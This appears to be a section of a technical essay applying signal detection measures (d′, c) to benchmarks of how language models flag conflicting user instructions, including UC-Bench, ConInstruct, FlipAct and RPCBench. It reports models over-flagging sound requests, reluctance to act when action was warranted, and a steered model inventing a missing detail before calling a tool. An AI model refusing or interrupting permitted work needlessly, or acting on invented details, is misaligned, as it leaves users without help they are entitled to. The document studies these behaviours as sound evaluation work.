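Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model flags conflict items and control items equally often. A positive c means the model is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means it flags readily. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of c's sign.

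An example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows why ordinary accuracy can't replace these measures. Two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other says it to 98% and 50%. Their scores are 84% and 74% correct, which looks like a difference in memory. But d′ is about 2 for both, and the second person scores lower because they say "old" more readily.

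### Three models on 200 items

Suppose three models each take a test with 100 conflict items and 100 control items. The model called Always flags every item, Careful flags few and Eager flags many.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.58 |
| Eager | 95 | 60 | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Careful | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

For Careful, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 2.12, and negating half their sum gives a c of 0.22. Ranking the models by hit rate gives Always, Eager, Careful, the reverse of their order by d′.

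Under the same assumptions, d′ can be converted into the probability that a model would pick out the conflict when given one conflict item and one control item side by side. This is about 93% for Careful, whose d′ is 2.12, 84% for Eager and 50% for Always. The theory also predicts how a model would perform with a different threshold. If Eager became strict enough to flag only 10% of the control items, it would catch about 54% of the conflicts, compared with Careful's 80%.

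The row for Always needs a correction, because z(100%) is infinite. One remedy, called the log-linear correction, adds half a flag to each count and one item to each total:

- H = (hits + ½) / (conflict items + 1)
- F = (false alarms + ½) / (control items + 1)

For Always, both rates become 100.5/101, or 99.5%, so d′ is 0 and c is −2.58. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this correction apply it to every model, including those without extreme rates. The correction would lower Careful's d′ only from 2.12 to 2.09.

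The correction distorts d′ in small or unbalanced tests. A perfect model gets a d′ of 5.16 with 100 items of each kind but only 3.96 with 20 of each, so perfect scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. If the test has 100 conflict items and 300 control items, Always gets a d′ of −0.36, although it can't tell the items apart. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts along with d′ and c.

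The two systems in Panda's comparison have similar d′ values but very different values of c. The simple lookup system, with 97% hits and 43% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.9. MindTwin, with 42% hits and 2% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 1.1. MindTwin objects much less readily, which may make it more pleasant to use, but these figures don't show that it is better at recognising contradictions. With so few controls, one more false alarm would change MindTwin's d′ noticeably.

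### When conflicts are rare

Half the items in the test above are conflicts, but in a real project most requests conflict with nothing. Suppose a team makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are conflicts. If the rates from the test hold, the three models will produce these flags:

| Model | Conflicts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | 980 | 2% |
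| Eager | 19 | 588 | 3% |
| Careful | 16 | 98 | 14% |

In the test, 80 of Careful's 90 flags were right, but on the project only 16 of 114 are, even though the model behaves the same way. The team would get about six false alarms for every correct flag.

With a stricter threshold for flagging, Careful would raise fewer false alarms but miss more conflicts. At the same d′ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch about eight of the 20 conflicts and raise about ten false alarms, so nearly half its flags would be right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed conflict compares with that of a needless interruption.

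The figure of 98 false alarms is probably too high because control items are deliberately difficult. A model that wrongly flags 10% of look-alikes won't flag 10% of requests to fix a typo. If only 100 of the 980 harmless requests resemble conflicts and the model never flags the rest, it will raise ten false alarms, and 16 of its 26 flags will be right. To predict how often a model will bother its users, a tester needs to know how common look-alikes and sanctioned changes are in real projects. A random sample of everyday requests would help the tester estimate this.

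### How many control items a test needs

Because most requests are harmless, even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent matters, and a small test can't measure a rate that low. Suppose a model raises no false alarms on 20 control items. A model with a true rate of 14% would do that about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the result is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 14%. On the project with 980 harmless requests, a 14% rate would mean about 137 false alarms.

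After a clean run on n control items, the upper limit is roughly 3/n:

| Control items, none flagged | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A test with some false alarms leaves a similar range of possible true rates. Careful's ten false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 5.5% to 17%. If the rate were 5.5%, about 23% of its flags on the project would be right, and if it were 17%, about 9% would be.

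These limits apply separately to each type of control item. A tester who splits 300 items equally between look-alikes and sanctioned changes can rule out rates above 2% for each type, not 1%. The calculation also assumes the items are independent. Thirty requests about the same EU rule in the same project history give less information than 30 requests from 30 projects, because a model that misreads the rule may fail on all of them. Ten runs of one item aren't independent either. Dong and colleagues allow for this by treating all questions about the same situation as one unit when they calculate uncertainty.

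### Equal accuracy with opposite behaviour

FlipAct, a set of questions by Dong and colleagues about when to use a physical tool, is the most thorough attempt to separate sensitivity from criterion in language models. It doesn't cover project decisions, but its design solves a problem that conflict tests also have.

The problem appears in two models they ran on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model should call a software tool or hold back, for instance to ask for a missing detail. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the shares correct on the two kinds of example), at 0.65 and 0.64. Their criteria were +0.76 and −0.64. These numbers imply that Gemma called the tool on roughly 40% of the examples that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, while Phi called it on about 86% and 58%. Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often,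 but a table of accuracy scores would show them as nearly equal.

In this work, a hit means acting when action is right, so a positive c means reluctance to act. In a test where a hit means flagging a conflict, the same reluctance would give a negative c. Swapping the roles of acting and flagging reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

FlipAct questions come in groups of four, called quads. One quad combines two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with two states of a room, very dry and dangerously wet. Each question describes the room, states the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The humidifier is right for the dry room and wrong for the wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, so a model that knows what a humidifier does but ignores the state of the room will get half of them wrong. A minimal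 pair of requests works similarly, with the project history in place of the room.

Each question also has a score for how much the tool helps. The state of the room is a number, where 0 is normal, and the tool changes it by a fixed number of steps. The score is the room's distance from 0 before the tool is used minus its distance afterward. A very dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, so the score is 2 − 0 = +2. The dehumidifier subtracts 3 and leaves the room at −5, so its score is 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero.

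Dong and colleagues plot how often a model answers yes at each score and fit a curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion, which has the same zero point for every model. They tested 44 open-weight models on 1,880 questions. Sensitivity rose with size within a model family and agreed with d′ on three of four other benchmarks. The criterion didn't follow size. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 (reluctant to act) and −1.10 (too ready to act). Of the 21 models that answered without extended reasoning and had a reliable estimate, 18 were reluctant to act.

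An ordinary yes/no benchmark has no such fixed zero, because c is the distance of the model's threshold from the midpoint between that benchmark's own two kinds of item. Suppose control items about typos produce evidence averaging 0, conflict items average 2, and a model flags anything above 1. It will catch 84% of the conflicts and flag 16% of the controls, so c is 0. If the tester then replaces the typos with look-alikes that average 1, the model still flags anything above 1, but this now includes half the controls, and c falls to −0.5. A reader comparing the two tests would wrongly conclude that the model had become more ready to flag.

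FlipAct's criterion doesn't predict behaviour elsewhere very well. Over 18 models it had almost no correlation with c on When2Call, and the only clear correlation, on a benchmark of function calls, depended on three models. The criterion also depends on which replies are permitted. A decision model called JEV had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged a single statement, but +0.02 when it could choose between calling, asking and declining. Asking "Is there a conflict, yes or no?" may therefore measure a different criterion from the one that applies when the assistant can also mention the point and carry on.

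### Moving the criterion

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues did this by steering a model, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it answers. They then trained an unsteered copy of the model to imitate the steered one, so that the change became part of the copy's weights.

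All four models they trained this way became more ready to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. For Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.33 to −2.11, while the steepness rose from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. A random pattern of the same strength moved the crossing point no more than a fifth as far. On all six other benchmarks they tried, the criterion also shifted towards acting. But a stricter test could rule out a sizeable change in sensitivity for only two of the four models, so the evidence better supports a criterion that is mostly, rather than perfectly, separate from sensitivity.

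Steering Qwen3-8B corrected some wrong refusals to act but added more wrong tool calls. When a user gave an airline, a name and a ticket number and asked for the status of a flight, the original model held back although it had everything it needed, and the steered version called the tool. When a user asked for a temperature reading without saying for what period, the original model held back, but the steered version invented a period and went ahead. Steering turned nine wrong refusals into calls on 300 requests that needed a tool, and added 21 wrong calls on 300 that didn't. The original model was already slightly too ready to act, so steering made it worse overall.

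Some of the apparent reluctance also came from a preference for answering "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly answered "No", which now meant approving its use. The same could happen with "Does this request conflict with an earlier decision?", so it is worth also asking "Is this request compatible with every earlier decision?"

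Training on correct answers raised sensitivity on new FlipAct questions and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to other benchmarks. Similarly, an assistant trained on a balanced set of conflict and control items might show better judgement about storage rules but not about tone or deadlines. The only way to find out is to test it on kinds of decision that weren't in the training set.

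Prompts can also move the criterion, c. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. On average, c moved by 1.19, while sensitivity, d′, changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. If a test prompt warns of possible conflicts, the test will measure a readiness to flag that users won't see when their own prompts lack that warning.

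This also suggests a more favorable interpretation of the experiment in which He and colleagues told models to look for contradictions. With that prompt, GPT-4o had a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of −0.75. If a milder prompt could keep the same sensitivity but lower the false-alarm rate to 5%, the model would still catch about 64% of the contradictions, far more than the 1% it caught without the prompt.

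A prompt may also change sensitivity, though. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, told two models to answer trivia questions more cautiously. The models' criteria barely moved, they refused 8% to 11% of the questions, and their sensitivity fell slightly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, changed both criterion and sensitivity.

### When the spreads differ

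The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence varies equally for conflict and control items. Cacioli tested the matching assumption for trivia, using 168,000 answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, and Cacioli measured how well this separated right answers from wrong ones.

The test works by trying many thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F). With equal spreads, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence for right answers varied about 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as the evidence for wrong ones. When the slope s is known, a better measure of sensitivity is

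d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [s·z(H) − z(F)],

which equals d′ when s is 1. With a slope of 0.6, Careful would have a d_a of 2.17 and Eager 0.89, so the gap between them would be wider than d′ suggests. With a slope of 1.42 it would narrow to 2.02 against 1.70. Their order would reverse only above a slope of about 1.9.

In other cases the assumption can create a difference that isn't there. After Dong and colleagues shifted Qwen3-8B's criterion, its d′ on one benchmark rose by 0.72, a large apparent gain in ability, while the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen "act" example above a "hold back" example fell by about one percentage point. That chance doesn't depend on any threshold. The slope on that benchmark was 1.42, and the shift in criterion alone had raised d′.

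These slopes shouldn't go into the formula for a conflict test, because trivia answers are very different from project decisions and a check by hand found that Cacioli's scoring program had marked about 30% of the right answers wrong. Conflict items probably do vary more than control items, since some break a rule from the previous message and others break one from weeks ago. But a single pair of rates can't show whether they do, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, because it gives only one point on the line.

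To get more points, the tester can ask the model to rate each request from 1 ("certainly compatible") to 6 ("certainly a conflict") and calculate a pair of rates for every possible cut-off. With minimal pairs, an even simpler method is to show both requests together and ask which one breaks a decision. The model only has to compare the two, so its criterion doesn't matter and percentage correct is a fair measure. But the question reveals that there is a conflict, so a good score shows only that the model can recognise conflicts. The tester still needs ordinary requests to see whether it would mention them.

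## Tests that ask models to label a request

In a labelling test, the model doesn't do any project work. The tester shows it a conversation, points to the latest message and asks which category that message belongs to. Labels are easy to score because nobody has to decide whether a vague remark counts as a flag. But the wording of the question also reveals that a conflict is possible, which a user's ordinary request doesn't do.

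The labelling test closest to the booking team's situation is UC-Bench, by Wang and colleagues. It has 300 dialogues with three labels:

| Label in UC-Bench | Dialogues | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit conflict | 127 | Conflict item |
| Explicit revision | 86 | Sanctioned change |
| Normal dialogue | 87 | Ordinary request that conflicts with nothing |

Wang and colleagues illustrate an implicit conflict with a user planning a relaxing weekend for "my wife and kids" who wants quiet places the children can enjoy. The user then asks the assistant to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The new plans suit adults, and the user hasn't said the children are staying home.

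The conflict label is reasonable, but less certain than the one on a backup to Virginia, because parents can hire a babysitter for one evening, while the team can't do anything to put Virginia in the EU. Some of the conflicts that models "miss" in UC-Bench may therefore be ones that a sensible reader wouldn't call conflicts.

### Conflicts written to order

The dialogues come from WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT, three collections of real conversations with chatbots. For the WildChat part, Wang and colleagues sampled 4,000 conversations and used rules and a language model to select the 152 that looked most suitable for studying conflicts. Two annotators then labelled the last user message in each. Most were normal and a few were explicit revisions, but the annotators could not reliably label any as an implicit conflict.

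Finding no conflicts in 152 messages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The estimate covers one message per conversation, and the conversations are short. Conflicts may be more common in long projects, where users have more earlier decisions to forget. Still, a test in which 42% of the messages are conflicts has far more of them than everyday use.

Since users hadn't supplied the conflicts, the annotators wrote them by adding one more user message to each conversation, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators each wrote a version, and three evaluators judged whether each version fitted its intended category and sounded natural. A version needed two votes to pass. The evaluators were unanimous on 86% to 89% of the versions, depending on the subset. But they knew which category the writer had intended, so their agreement is a weaker check than agreement among people who hadn't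 seen the label.

Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa values for the three-way labels of 0.87 for WildChat, 0.76 for ShareGPT and 0.69 for LMSYS. These values measure agreement on the users' original messages, before anyone had written the conflicts. The WildChat value mostly shows that two people can tell a revision from an ordinary continuation, and it gives almost no evidence about whether they would agree on what counts as a conflict.

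The writing instructions also tied the wording to the label. Implicit conflicts had to avoid obvious signs of replacement or cancellation, and explicit revisions had to make the change clear. A model can therefore recognise many revisions from phrases like "change it to" without working out what changed. (The benchmark's definition also accepts a bare new value as a revision, the boundary dispute described earlier.) These instructions would not produce an item like "Instead of weekly, back up the customer database nightly to Virginia", which revises one decision and conflicts with another.

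The normal dialogues are probably too easy as controls. Each ends with the user's actual next message, and nobody chose those messages for their resemblance to a conflict. Messages that resemble a conflict but don't contain one would probably cause more false alarms.

### Recovering the false alarms

Wang and colleagues first let 16 models reply freely to the 60 conflicts in the WildChat subset. One of the 16, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each reply, including its own, recognised the conflict. The average recognition rate was the 19.79% mentioned earlier, and the best models reached 31.67%. Wang and colleagues did not score free replies to the controls, so this part of the study gives no false-alarm rate.

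The same models then labelled all 300 dialogues. Their conflict recall, which is the hit rate under another name, ranged from 4.72% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini to 55.12% for Kimi K2.6. The results don't include a false-alarm rate here either, but they do include macro-recall, the plain average of the recall on the three labels. Taking out the conflicts leaves the average for the two control classes:

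average control recall = (3 × macro-recall − conflict recall) / 2

For GPT-5.5 this is (3 × 60.27 − 11.02) / 2, or about 85%. The last three rows of the table show a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training. Wang and colleagues trained one copy on examples made with a method adapted from MultiTurnInstruct, an earlier benchmark of entangled instructions, and another on examples from their own method.

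| Model | Conflict recall | Average control recall | Highest possible average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 85% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 80% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 84% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 13% | 76% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MultiTurnInstruct-style data | 82% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Wang and colleagues' best version | 84% | 79% | 21% |

A false alarm is a control labelled as a conflict. The last column is only an upper limit on false alarms, because some of the errors it counts are harmless. For example, if a model labels "Drop the EU rule" as normal dialogue, the label is wrong, but an assistant that relied on it would still carry out the request.

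The WildChat subset has 60 conflicts and only 20 controls of each class, so few combinations of whole-number counts can produce a model's published scores. The counts below reproduce the published precision (the share of messages given a label that deserve it), macro-recall, F1 (which combines precision with recall) and conflict recall to two decimal places. The counts for Claude Opus 4.8 do so if one of its 100 answers contained no usable label.

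| Model | Conflicts caught, of 60 | Controls labelled wrongly, of 40 | False alarms among those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MultiTurnInstruct-style data | 49 | 14 | 12 |

The untrained and merely prompted models hardly ever labeled a control as a conflict. Nearly all their errors on controls came from confusing revisions with normal messages. With only 40 controls, a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 7%. In contrast, 12 of the 14 mistakes made by the model trained on MultiTurnInstruct-style data were false alarms.

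After training, that model caught 49 conflicts (82%), up from 5 (8%), and its false alarms rose from none to 12. Part of the increase in conflict recall came from flagging more of everything, which recall alone doesn't show. On these small numbers, Kimi K2.6 has a slightly higher d′ than the trained model (about 1.7 against 1.4), even though it catches far fewer conflicts.

Wang and colleagues' own training data seems to be better. Each example records which earlier requirement clashes with which new one, and a language model checks that pair before checking the whole dialogue. When they replaced this with a check of only the finished example, conflict recall fell from 84% to 24%. They also trained their best version with a reward for naming the right pair of requirements. This should discourage flagging a conflict on vague suspicion, though the reward raised conflict recall by less than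 a percentage point.

This version's control recall is 79%, slightly above the untrained model's 76%, but it may still have caught the extra conflicts at the expense of more false alarms. The untrained model's errors on the WildChat controls included no false alarms, so the trained model could be raising many more even with the same number of errors. Its published scores are averages over five runs, so its errors can't be reconstructed in the same way. Two other small models trained on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, had lower F1 scores than the trained Qwen model, although several of their conflict recall results were above 90%. Over-flagging would produce that pattern. A count of controls labelled as conflicts would show whether false alarms increased, and would take up one column in a table.

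### The same controls under three prompts

ConInstruct, by He and colleagues, puts the whole contradiction in a single message, so the test doesn't depend on memory of earlier messages. Its controls are 100 instructions that contain no conflict. The researchers added sentences that contradict earlier requirements in these instructions, producing 864 instructions with one conflict each, across nine types of conflict. Annotators revised items in which the conflict was vague, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words followed by a demand to be "brief".

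Only the contradictory requests have an extra sentence, and it always comes at the end. A fairer control would add a compatible sentence in the same place, such as "The email must contain at least three sentences" after a request for exactly five. This control would be a look-alike, and a model that flagged every added final sentence would fail it.

In the labelling test, the model explains its reasoning and then answers yes or no to whether the instruction contains conflicting requirements. He and colleagues report only F1 scores, but the false alarms can be worked out from the formula

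F1 = 2 × hits / (conflict items + hits + false alarms).

All nine kinds of clash share the same 100 controls, so a model's number of false alarms must be the same for all nine scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 88.5% on several kinds, which is 200/226 and corresponds to 100 hits and 26 false alarms. The same calculation gives 8 false alarms for DeepSeek-R1, 13 for GPT-4o, 72 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 91 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

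Gemini 1.5 Flash's average F1 was 67.1%, while a program that answered "yes" every time would have averaged about 66%. When half the items are conflicts, a model can get a fairly high F1 by over-flagging, so F1 is a poor substitute for a false-alarm rate.

The average F1 score can also make two quite different models look alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 86.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, but the older model raised 9 false alarms and the newer one 26. The older model caught 47 of 100 conflicts between a required phrase and a keyword rule, such as a phrase that contained a banned word. The newer one caught all of them.

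The experiment described earlier, in which He and colleagues told four models to look for contradictions and ask about them, used the same 100 controls. The table shows how many of the controls each model wrongly treated as conflicts in that experiment, with and without that prompt, and in the yes/no test.

| Model | Instruction alone | Yes/no question | Told to check and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 13 | 40 |
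| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 9 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 14 | 22 |

Each row uses the same controls, so the differences come from the prompt. GPT-4o caught about 85% of the conflicts when it answered yes or no, and 96% when told to check and ask. Its d′ is about 2 with both prompts, which suggests that the second prompt mostly lowered its threshold for objecting.

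GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on these instructions is 0%, 13% or 40%, depending on what is being measured, so no single figure can be quoted as the model's false-alarm rate. The 0% figure is the closest to ordinary use, but the model reached it by ignoring real conflicts as well.

### Objecting to sound engineering requirements

Engineers who design complex systems write requirements, sentences stating what the system must do, and then review them for faults. These reviews cover more than contradictions, so a model's performance on them is only indirect evidence of how well it flags contradictory instructions. But a model reviewing requirements must similarly decide whether to raise a problem or leave a sound sentence alone.

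In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten Claude and GPT models on 13 requirements for a robotic device meant for the International Space Station. The models judged each requirement against seven quality criteria, such as whether it was complete, unambiguous and necessary. With two further categories, "no issues" and "unsure", each review consisted of 117 yes/no judgments. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on the right answers. The models should have reported a problem in about 26% of the judgments. Each model did the review 100 times.

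Models that object to most sound requirements would be a striking finding, but the overall results don't show that. The median false-alarm rate ran from 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.4, and misses were the larger problem. GPT-5 found the most faults, at 47%, with 24% false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found 33%. (The abstract attributes 47% detection and 11% false alarms to the best Anthropic model, but the detailed results give those figures for different models.)

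These are rates per judgment, and a person reading the review would care more about the rate per requirement. That rate can't be calculated from this study, because all 13 requirements had at least one real fault, but it could be much higher. If a model had an 11% chance of a false alarm on each of seven criteria, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly object to 56% of sound requirements. The errors actually clustered on certain criteria, so 56% is only a rough guide.

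The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that compares each request with a list of standing decisions. With 20 decisions and a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, it would interrupt about a third of harmless requests. A test that puts one decision in each project history wouldn't reveal this.

The models did far better on a second set, 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5's false-alarm rate fell from 24% to 3%, and GPT-5.4's from 26% to 4%. The faults in the students' requirements were more obvious, which may also have made it easier to see when a requirement had none. Changing the set of requirements affected the false-alarm rate more than switching between any two of the ten models did on the first set.

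In *MARQ*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same 13 space-station requirements. Under each criterion, they added a checklist of rules describing how experts apply it. The figures are medians over 100 runs.

| Model | Faults found, without and with the checklist | False alarms, without and with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% → 83% | 26% → 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% → 90% | 34% → 41% |
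| Gemma 3 12B | 17% → 57% | 32% → 20% |

The checklist helped all three models find faults, but it also made GPT-5.6 Sol object more often to sound judgments. That model's d′ still rose, because its hits increased much more than its false alarms. In a test of conflict flags, the same list of project rules could make one assistant better at telling real conflicts from compatible instructions, but make another flag conflicts that aren't there more often.

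Models did flag most of the sound requirements on some individual criteria. With or without the checklist, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled every requirement incomplete in the median run, including all 11 that the experts considered complete. Claude Opus 5 wrongly flagged 73% of those 11 without the checklist and 9% with it. When the criterion was whether a requirement correctly reflected the system's purpose, the checklist eliminated GPT-5.6 Sol's misses, but with it the model wrongly flagged two of the four sound requirements in every run.

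Two out of four is a result from a very small sample, even if the model repeats it every time. The same experts supplied the answer key and the reasoning behind the checklist, so a false alarm here means a departure from their reading of the criteria. People can easily disagree about whether a sentence is "complete", and an audit of the alarms, like the one Mazaheri and Mazaheri did for mathematics, would probably find that a fair number were defensible.

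### From a label to a reply

Some models recognise more conflicts in ordinary replies than when asked to label requests, so a labelling test does not always show the most that a model can notice. In UC-Bench, Wang and colleagues tested 16 models both ways on the same 60 WildChat conflicts. On average, the models labelled 25% as conflicts and recognised 20% in free replies, but five models did better in free replies. GPT-5.5 recognised 18 of the conflicts when it answered the user and only 7 when asked for a label.

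Writing a full itinerary may make a model work out what the children will do during the jazz show, while in a labelling task it can choose a label from the words "also add" alone. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B did roughly that in the family-trip example, noting that the activities might not suit children but then taking "also add" as a sign that the user was extending the plan. Alternatively, the automatic judge may have given credit for loose remarks, such as a suggestion to find a babysitter. Across the 16 models the two measures were clearly related (a correlation of 0.72), but each explained only about half the variation in the other.

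A labelling test is good for finding out which distinctions a model can draw when asked about conflicts. If the model still labels "Drop the EU rule" as a conflict, it has misunderstood the cancellation, and a tester can see this without reading long replies. The test is much less useful for predicting how often the model would interrupt a user who hadn't asked it to look for conflicts.

The exception is a product that uses the labels directly. Wang and colleagues propose a small, separate model that reads each message before the assistant replies and reports any conflict. The assistant could then ask the user about it, so false alarms would lead to needless questions. Suppose 20 of a project's 1,000 messages were conflicts. A monitor with the same error rates that the model trained on MultiTurnInstruct-style data had on WildChat would give about 16 correct warnings and 294 false ones.

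## Experiments that compare replies with and without the fault

In a labelling test, the question prompts the model to look for a conflict. A paired experiment avoids this. The tester sends the model both halves of a minimal pair, a sound request and a faulty one, in the same context and lets it reply freely to each. A judge then records whether the model objected in each reply.

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) compared recommendation assistants' replies to requests with and without a fault. Each prompt contains a summary of the user's past choices and a short catalogue. The faulty request either relies on something the prompt contradicts or can't support, or asks for something the assistant can't or shouldn't do.

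| Sound request | Faulty request | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a book "published by The New Press" | Says that Harvard University Press published the same book | The catalogue lists The New Press |
| Asks whether a café will be open on Sunday at 10 | Assumes the café is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives | Sunday hours of 7:00 to 14:30 |
| Asks which kneepads cost less in the catalogue | Asks which kneepads are in a two-hour flash sale at a local shop | Catalogue prices only |
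| Asks which of two cycling accessories suits a night rider | Asks the same, then orders one and schedules the delivery | The assistant can only recommend |

The control experiment used 400 pairs and 11 models, all older than the current generation. The models objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests (a false-alarm rate of 0.55%) and 2,176 of 4,400 faulty ones (a hit rate of 49.45%). Pooled across models, these rates give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3, so the models could tell many of the requests apart but were reluctant to object. The false-alarm rate is too low for general suspicion to explain the hits.

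The hit rate varied widely by type of fault. On the full benchmark of 4,623 faulty requests, the models detected 63% of those that contradicted themselves or the context, the type closest to conflict items, but only 10% of those that lacked information needed for a definite answer.

### Paired discrimination

*Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the model objects to the faulty request and leaves the sound one alone:

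paired discrimination = P(no objection to the sound request and an objection to the faulty one)

In *RPCBench* this happened in 2,158 of 4,400 pairs, or 49.05%. It is close to the rule by which Liu and colleagues give an agent a point only if it handles both versions of a task correctly. The other outcomes follow from the published counts:

| | Objects to the faulty request | Doesn't object to the faulty request |
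|---|---|---|
| Objects to the sound request | 18 | 6 |
| Doesn't object to the sound request | 2,158 | 2,218 |

Of the 24 false alarms, 18 occurred in pairs where the same model also objected to the faulty request. If the two kinds of objection were unrelated, we would expect about 12. Perhaps models tend to object in some contexts whatever the user asks, or a few models object more readily than the rest, but 24 cases are too few to conclude much.

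Paired discrimination adds little here. With so few false alarms, it had to lie between 48.90% and 49.45%, whichever pairs they occurred in. It is more informative when false alarms are common. Suppose models P and Q each see 100 pairs and object to 60 of the faulty requests and 30 of the sound ones.

| | Objects to the faulty request only | Objects to both | Objects to the sound request only | Objects to neither | Paired discrimination |
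|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30% |
| Model Q | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60% |

Models P and Q have the same hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. Model P raises false alarms only in pairs where it also objects to the faulty request, which suggests that it is reacting to the subject. Model Q gets twice as many pairs right but gets 30 backwards. For both models, the number of pairs right minus the number backwards is 30, because that difference always equals hits minus false alarms. It is hard to call Q the better model, so a tester should publish all four counts.

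### How hard the sound requests were

Most of the sound requests probably weren't look-alikes. If they had been, a false-alarm rate of 0.55% would be excellent. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the pairs, and told them that the visible evidence must fully support the sound request and leave only one answer, which gives the tested model little reason to doubt the request.

The publisher pair is the most demanding of the examples above, because its sound version also makes a claim that a careful model would check. However, the catalogue confirms that claim at once, whereas a look-alike such as "Copy the marketing images to the Virginia bucket" requires the model to notice that a rule doesn't apply even though it seems to. The sound version of the cycling request is easier still, since it only lacks the sentence that causes the problem. As with ConInstruct's controls,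 adding a harmless sentence, such as "Also, please tell me what the light costs," would make it harder.

The screening may also have made the pairs easier. The two models reviewed each other's pairs, and people then removed only duplicates. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this kind of screening on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The AI reviewers missed most of the pairs that people rejected, and the pairs they did flag were hard for language models, so removing those pairs would make a test easier. Grammar is very different from shopping advice, and the models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so this is only a reason to be cautious.

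The scoring may also be inaccurate. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a reply objected. Their published instructions state that the request contains an error and explain why, which would be false for a sound request, and Chen and colleagues don't explain what the judges saw instead. Human annotators disagreed with the judges about detection in 4.8% of a sample of 500 replies, almost nine times the false-alarm rate. Errors are probably rarer on sound requests, but if the judges missed an objection in one reply in 50, the true false-alarm rate would be about 2.5%. Chen and colleagues also report only the total for all models, 24 false alarms. If one model had raised them all, its rate would be 6%.

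Even so, the models clearly didn't object to many ordinary requests. That fits the earlier result for GPT-4o, which questioned none of ConInstruct's sound instructions until a prompt told it to look for contradictions. Two other studies found higher rates when the task required a verdict:

- In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two models had to state what a supplied text said, what they themselves knew, and whether the two conflicted. They reported a conflict for 12.7% and 14.2% of records in which the text was right. Some of these reports may have been accurate descriptions of a mistaken belief, so they aren't all false alarms in the usual sense.
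- In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), researchers asked five older models to find problems in database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B objected to 7 of 15 correct queries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5, while two models objected to none. With 15 queries per model, the differences weren't statistically significant.

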